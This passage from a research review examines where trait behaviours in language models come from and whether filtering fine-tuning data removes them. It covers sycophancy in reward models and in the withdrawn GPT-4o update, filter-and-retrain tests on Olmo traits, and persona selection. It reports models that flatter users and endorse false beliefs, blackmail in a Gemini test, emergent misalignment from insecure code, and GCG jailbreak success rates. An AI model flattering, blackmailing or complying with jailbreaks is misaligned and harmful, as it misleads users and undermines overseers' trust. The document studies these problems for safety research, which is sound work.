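and the reward favours correction overall.

They then measured the gap in public reward models by having a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt in which the user was mistaken. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. They also had a model write several responses and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on prompts where agreeing responses scored higher, and reduced it on the others. They derived a penalty on agreement that prevents the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't test it in training.

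This mechanism would leave a very different pattern in the data from the one in Olmo 3. Only mixed pairs can create the bias, and Claude Sonnet 5 found just 9,895 of them among Olmo 3's 260,000 pairs. That is about 4% of the data, which a developer could find and remove. But Olmo 3's mixed pairs don't favour false beliefs. When exactly one response endorsed a user's false claim, it was chosen only 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the claim was true.

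The two accounts are compatible because they describe different ways sycophancy can arise. Shapira and colleagues let the reward for each prompt vary freely, so a comparison about one prompt has no effect on another. A neural network shares its parameters across prompts, so pairs about unrelated subjects can change how it responds to an objection. The two-model pairs also use no human labels, so the Olmo 3 result neither confirms nor refutes the claim that human raters reward agreement.

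### Training for warmth

SFT data can have a similar indirect effect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes fine-tuning on conversations in which a language model had rewritten the assistant's replies. That model was instructed to add empathy, reassurance and a tone like that of a trusted friend, while keeping every factual detail unchanged. The fine-tuned models were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs.

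Here too, a single decision affected all the examples, and a search for replies that endorse false claims would miss it. Unlike the difference between two teachers, warmth is easy to see, so a judge looking for it could find these replies, but someone would first have to suspect that warmth was the cause. The rewriting model's instructions also included validating users' feelings, which is close to some definitions of sycophancy, so the data were less neutral than Olmo 3's.

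The sycophancy direction of Yang and colleagues may partly measure a cheerful tone. The result also suggests that this tone could be part of the cause of sycophancy, although it may look like contamination.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The training data behind the best-known case of sycophancy in a released product has not been published. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 and began withdrawing the update the next day.

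OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to its fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

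If that is right, part of the cause was a weaker restraint on sycophancy, which no list of influential examples would include. In the earlier one-parameter model, with 10 sycophantic examples and an opposing pull of strength 10, the trait settles at $10/(10+10) = 0.5$. Halving the opposing pull raises it to 0.67 with the same sycophantic examples.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no experiments that isolated the cause. Its standard tests and a small user trial had both looked good, and none of its release checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI usually tested adjustments separately before combining them, which shows what each one can do alone. If the sycophancy came from their combination, finding the cause would require retraining the full update with one change left out at a time.

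## Why filtering removes some traits and leaves others

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* gives a reason to try filtering at the SFT stage, where it may seem more promising than in preference training. Researchers compared two pretrained Gemini models that had been given only SFT with their released versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two versions of each model scored about the same on tests of alignment, refusal and cheating at programming tasks. If pretraining and SFT determine so much of a model's behaviour, removing the right SFT examples ought to change it.

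Rosser and Lee tested this on seven traits of an Olmo model, and it clearly worked for only one of them.

### A cheap copy of Olmo 3's fine-tuning

Rosser and Lee needed a fine-tune that the two of them could repeat dozens of times, so they trained a LoRA adapter on only about 25,000 examples. They started from the checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B that Ai2 saved after mid-training. The examples were a 1% sample of the SFT data for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering. The sample kept the original proportions of each category but left out examples longer than 8,192 tokens.

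They picked seven traits that differed between the fine-tuned model and its starting checkpoint:

- using bold type and similar formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

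Besides EK-FAC, three other kinds of scorer ranked all the training examples for each trait. One was a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to separate responses that strongly showed the trait from responses that strongly avoided it. The activation method gave an example a high score if fine-tuning had changed the model's activations on it in the same direction as on prompts that bring out the trait. The third was a language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which rated each example from −5 to 5.

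Rosser and Lee ran a filter-and-retrain test on each ranking, removing first the top 10% of examples and then the top 25%.

### One trait out of seven

Refusal was the only trait that fell clearly further than it did when examples were removed at random. The probe also seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but that retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant, and it scored like the starting checkpoint on the other traits too. A trait score can therefore fall because the model has become worse at answering questions.

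Rosser and Lee also removed increasing amounts of data, following the judge's ranking, for the trait of presenting both sides. The trait declined, but no faster than when they removed examples at random. An additive trait would behave this way, as would any trait that depends on the model having trained enough to act as an assistant at all.

Removing the 2,500 highest-ranked documents didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. This result is more surprising because only 50 documents (about 0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern", and about 300 contain the word "feeling".

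That doesn't prove all 50 documents were among the 2,500. The judge was told to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging, so it may have missed some plain instances. Deleting the 50 by keyword and retraining would be a simple check.

Editing the data to strip out the asterisks that mark bold type didn't work either. In Rosser and Lee's test, the share of answers containing bold type stayed the same. This is harder to explain than a failed filter, because training on plain text should directly lower the probability of those asterisks. The measure also counts an answer with one bold word the same as an answer with twenty, so it wouldn't detect a drop in the amount of bold type per answer. The result needs replication before it can support strong conclusions.

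Rosser and Lee then fine-tuned the same checkpoint on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the traits appeared anyway. The tendencies to use bold type and to validate feelings were weaker than after training on the full sample, and refusal didn't increase.

A further experiment tested whether the refusal examples were the cause by adding to the coding data the 25% of documents that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal. Refusal returned, and it was more common than in the model trained without the top 10%. Refusal therefore behaves as a concentrated trait should, since removing the top-ranked documents reduces it and adding them restores it, although a quarter of the data is not a small part.

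### A positive control with a known cause

Rosser and Lee applied the same scorers to the testbed with reckless financial advice, where the cause is known. They removed 6,000 of its 12,000 examples with each method and measured misalignment on 800 responses.

| Method | Reckless examples left | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
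| Activation change | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Judge | 163 | 0% |
| True labels | 0 | 0% |

The judge found 97% of the reckless examples and eliminated the misalignment. The probe and the activation method also did much better than chance. EK-FAC, which Rosser and Lee had treated as the best available influence method, differed from random removal by only about one standard error, so the control gives it little support.

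EK-FAC removed more reckless examples than the activation method did, yet left twice as much misalignment, so its poor result isn't simply a failure to find the right source. With 800 responses each, the difference is about four standard errors, not counting variation between training runs. Probably either some reckless examples do more harm than others, or some of the ordinary chats that EK-FAC removed were limiting the misalignment. The number of examples a method removes from the bad source is therefore only a rough guide to how well filtering will work.

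### Why success on a planted source doesn't carry over

The control shows that three of the four scorers can find a cause when one exists. But finding the cause is easier here than for a natural trait, partly because each method could remove more data. The limit was half the dataset, exactly the number of bad examples, compared with 10% or 25% for the natural traits.

If the limit in the control had been 10%, a perfect scorer would have removed 1,200 reckless examples and left 4,800. Random removal left only 2,981, yet about three quarters of the misalignment remained. So at 10%, even filtering with perfect scores would probably have achieved little, and the cause would have looked diffuse even though it was a single, easily recognisable source.

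The cause was also visible in the text. A judge can identify reckless financial advice, but it may find nothing in a correct coding answer that would lead a model to present both sides of a political question.

When a trait's source is planted, removing all of it is also guaranteed to work, because the remaining data doesn't produce the trait. *Anatomy of Post-Training* filtered individual tokens because removing every altered example would have reproduced the ordinary training run. Kowal and colleagues filtered mixtures that were half harmful by design, so their successes also came from data with a planted source. When a trait arises naturally, nobody knows whether training on any subset of the fine-tuning data would produce a model without it.

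### Taught or elicited

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the traits that remained after filtering. Fine-tuning may teach them through a faint signal spread over nearly all the data, so no filter can remove enough of it. Or fine-tuning may only elicit them from an assistant character the model could already play. They favour the second explanation for most of the seven traits.

According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, because it has to predict text written by or about many people. Post-training then selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant. On this account, training on a response makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response, including in ways the response doesn't show.

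Bayes' rule gives a simple version of this. For two personas, $A$ and $B$, and training examples with prompts $x_i$ and responses $y_i$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, A)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, B)}.$$

Suppose persona $A$ validates feelings and persona $B$ doesn't, and that each training response, whether or not it mentions feelings, is 1% more likely to come from $A$ than from $B$. If the odds start out even, 1,000 examples raise them to about 21,000 to 1 in favour of $A$. Removing any 100 examples still leaves the odds at about 7,700 to 1, so the model would end up as $A$ either way.

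In this calculation, a faint signal in every example selects a persona the model already has, so the two explanations can both be partly right. They differ on whether the trait itself is in the responses or was already in the model.

Some of the best evidence for persona selection comes from models that are trained to write insecure code and then express a wish to harm people. This largely stops if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, even though the training responses are the same. Marks and colleagues explain that writing flawed code on request isn't evidence of bad character. They also cite evidence that pretrained models already have a direction in activation space associated with the Assistant, which appears to represent helpful, professional people in those models.

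They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains. They also warn that current interpretability methods may detect features carried over from pretraining more easily than features learned later, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Giving the starting checkpoint the first words

Rosser and Lee also looked for the traits in the mid-trained model. Its answers are often off-topic, so they tried several ways of correcting for this.

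Two changes moved the mid-trained model's trait scores towards those of the fine-tuned model: starting its reasoning with "Okay," because it often begins that way, and comparing the two models only on answers that a judge identified as usable. These changes closed the gap completely for some traits, but a gap remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal. Starting with "Okay," didn't increase refusal at all.

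These are the same three traits that were weaker or absent after training on coding problems, which is good evidence that fine-tuning teaches at least part of them. But the comparison of usable answers uses very few responses, because only 14.5% of the mid-trained model's answers were usable, with a range of 4% to 30% by trait. With 100 responses per trait, 14 usable ones give a standard error of about 13 percentage points for a trait that appears half the time.

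Another test used responses in which the published Olmo model showed a trait. Each response was cut off just before the trait appeared, and both the mid-trained and the published model continued it. The mid-trained model often showed the trait too, except for refusal and validating feelings. This method avoids the problem of unusable answers, but the published model wrote the text before the cut, and that text could itself lead to the trait. For example, if an essay has just finished arguing for a policy, the case against it is a natural next paragraph for either model.

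The results for validating feelings don't fit neatly with either filtering or elicitation. Fine-tuning seems to teach models both to refuse and to validate feelings, but filtering removed only refusal. Harmful requests and refusals are easy to recognise, and coding problems give a model little practice at refusing. Sympathy comes in many milder forms, and a model could learn to validate feelings from replies that never use the word "valid".

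### Starting before mid-training

The assistant-like text in Ai2's mid-training mix complicates the experiment. Ettinger and colleagues list 1.1 billion tokens of Tülu 3 SFT data, 5 billion from the instruction dataset Flan, and about 8.3 billion of written-out reasoning. Ai2 also reused Tülu 3 data when it built Olmo 3's SFT data. The mid-training version joins the messages with blank lines and omits the special chat markers, but the conversations are of the same kind.

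Filtering the SFT sample may remove some examples only after the model has already seen them in mid-training. A trait could therefore depend on a small, identifiable set of documents and still survive filtering, because the model had already learned it from them. Showing that SFT elicits a trait doesn't show that the trait's causes are diffuse, since they may be in an earlier stage of training.

Rosser and Lee addressed this by repeating parts of the experiment from the checkpoint saved before mid-training. Producing a coherent assistant took four times as much training, and the assistant showed mostly the same traits. Filtering worked somewhat better than before, especially for validating feelings when they removed the top 10%. Training on a narrow subject also reproduced less of the full sample's effect.

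We would expect both changes if mid-training supplies part of the assistant persona. They don't show that fine-tuning taught the rest of it, since pretraining text also contains plenty of polite, helpful writing. Rosser and Lee couldn't check the pretrained checkpoint for latent traits because only 0.6% of its answers were usable, and starting its reasoning with "Okay," didn't help.

### Evidence that responses carry traits

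The coding-only runs seem to support elicitation strongly, since programming problems have nothing to do with politics or feelings, but they don't rule out teaching, because the same kinds of model wrote the responses throughout the data. According to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Olmo's SFT responses came from a mixture of two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. A coding answer from one of these models may reflect its general manner. Blank and colleagues found that ordinary-looking preference pairs can pass on differences between the models that wrote them.

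Google DeepMind's team tested the effect of the teacher by training their Gemini base model on responses to the same Olmo prompts from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. The students' rates of date confusion and blackmail tended to follow their teachers' rates. If almost any assistant data would elicit these traits, their rates shouldn't depend on the teacher.

The transfer also worked between models with different initial parameters. This is evidence against subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated data, but only if the teacher that generated the data started from the same parameters. A faint signal in the data would have to be more ordinary, such as mild examples of the trait that a filter misses.

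The evidence also conflicts with the simplest version of the persona explanation. If a single Gemini persona carried all of Gemini's traits, the traits should appear and disappear together. But the team found that the distress the model expressed after users repeatedly told it that it was wrong fell when the prompts changed but hardly depended on the teacher, unlike date confusion and blackmail.

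Blackmail had several possible sources. Using Gemini's responses on the 540 prompts where either model had role-played was enough to produce it, and using Olmo's on the same prompts was enough to prevent it. The team suggests that Gemini blackmails in the test because it readily plays a role. But using Gemini's responses on only 89 safety-dataset prompts that one of the models had refused also increased blackmail, as did most of the other small sets they tried. This is further evidence that the trait has redundant sources in the data.

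### A natural dataset where filtering helped

Filtering has had some success on ordinary fine-tuning data. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) removed the 20% of Tülu 3's 939,343 SFT examples whose gradients were most similar to those of about 43,000 unsafe responses from another dataset. To save computation, they left out the curvature matrix, calculated gradients for only the last four blocks of a small model, and compressed them. Scoring everything took an hour on eight GPUs.

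They then trained four models on the remaining data, with three random seeds each, and attacked them with GCG, which appends an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request to make the model comply. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Model | All data | Random removal | Judge | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
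| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Gradient filtering beat random removal on every model, and it also did so by about three to six percentage points against a multi-turn attack in ordinary language.

On Tülu 3, the gradient method did best and the judge worst, the reverse of their order in the control. The harmful advice in the control looked harmful, but little in Tülu 3 does, so the judge had few documents to flag. The judge filter removed almost the same share of each of three mathematics datasets, between 15.4% and 15.6%, as would be expected if most of their examples had tied scores and the filter chose among them arbitrarily. The gradient filter removed between 7.9% and 19.4% of the same datasets.

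The judge's disadvantage also depends on how much data the filter removes. Reddy and colleagues varied the amount for Llama 3.2 1B. When they removed 10%, the attack succeeded 35.0% of the time with the judge filter and 33.7% with the gradient filter, a difference well within the margin of error. The two filters clearly diverged only at 20%. At 40%, both left the model at least as easy to attack as one trained on all the data.

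This success fits the earlier pattern because resisting an attack is closely related to refusal, the one trait that Rosser and Lee could filter. The effect was partial, since the attack still worked on the filtered Qwen model 37% of the time. Reddy and colleagues didn't test sycophancy or any other specific trait, so the result doesn't show that filtering with gradients would remove the six traits that Rosser and Lee couldn't.

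It's also unclear why the filter works. The removed data included a disproportionate number of simple programming tasks, arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to run code. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a general habit of complying, but they stress that they haven't tested this. Such an effect would be the kind of faint signal the first explanation depends on. The filter also removed about 40% of two datasets built around harmful requests, including at least one response that was a refusal. Some examples may have scored highly because of their subject, not because they made the model less safe.

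### What the small scale could hide

Rosser and Lee used 100 prompts per trait, so the difference between two models has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points if the trait appears in 30% of answers. A filter that reduced a trait by ten points more than random removal did could easily have looked useless. The experiment rules out large effects of filtering, but not modest ones. It also involves 56 comparisons, across seven traits, four kinds of scorer and two removal sizes, and about three would pass an ordinary 5% significance test by chance.

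If the wording about valid feelings is as common in the full SFT data as in the 1% sample, it appears there in about 5,000 documents. The 50 in the sample may be too few to teach the habit, while 5,000 may be plenty, so filtering could do more in the full training run than in the small copy. The small copy was also a poor assistant, as a judge rated 49% of its answers usable, compared with 98% for the published model.

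LoRA may also bias the result towards elicitation. A short run that changes only a small set of added parameters may strengthen existing behaviors more easily than it teaches new ones. Repeating a few of the removals with full fine-tuning on more data would test this.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Deleting examples can't show where a trait comes from, because the trait should survive under both explanations. Replacing the responses is more informative. Researchers could keep all 25,000 prompts and have a teacher without the trait answer every one, including the coding problems. If a student trained on these answers still shows the trait, it didn't learn the trait from the original responses. If the trait disappears, either the student learned it from the original responses or training on them selected a persona that had it.

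To distinguish those two, researchers would also have to change the earlier training. They could repeat mid-training without the instruction data and reasoning traces, which make up about 14% of the mix, and then fine-tune on the original responses. They would have to train until the model was as usable as an assistant as before, because otherwise a lower trait score might only reflect worse answers.

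| After replacing the responses | After removing assistant data from mid-training | Most likely source of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Remains | Weakens | Mid-training, with almost any fine-tuning bringing it out |
| Disappears | Remains | The fine-tuning responses |
| Disappears | Weakens | A persona from mid-training that these responses select |
| Remains | Remains | Pretraining, the prompts, or either stage alone |

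The last case can be tested further by making both changes at once. If the trait then disappears, mid-training and the responses were each sufficient to produce it.

Nobody appears to have run the whole experiment. Google DeepMind's team has replaced the responses for its own traits but has not changed the earlier training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examines earlier data by searching an open corpus for documents that strongly activate features linked to misalignment. This search shows which kinds of text resemble the persona, but not which kinds created it. Filtering such documents out of pretraining or mid-training was beyond the project's budget. According to Morrison and colleagues, repeating mid-training for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model would take only about 2% as much computing time as pretraining.
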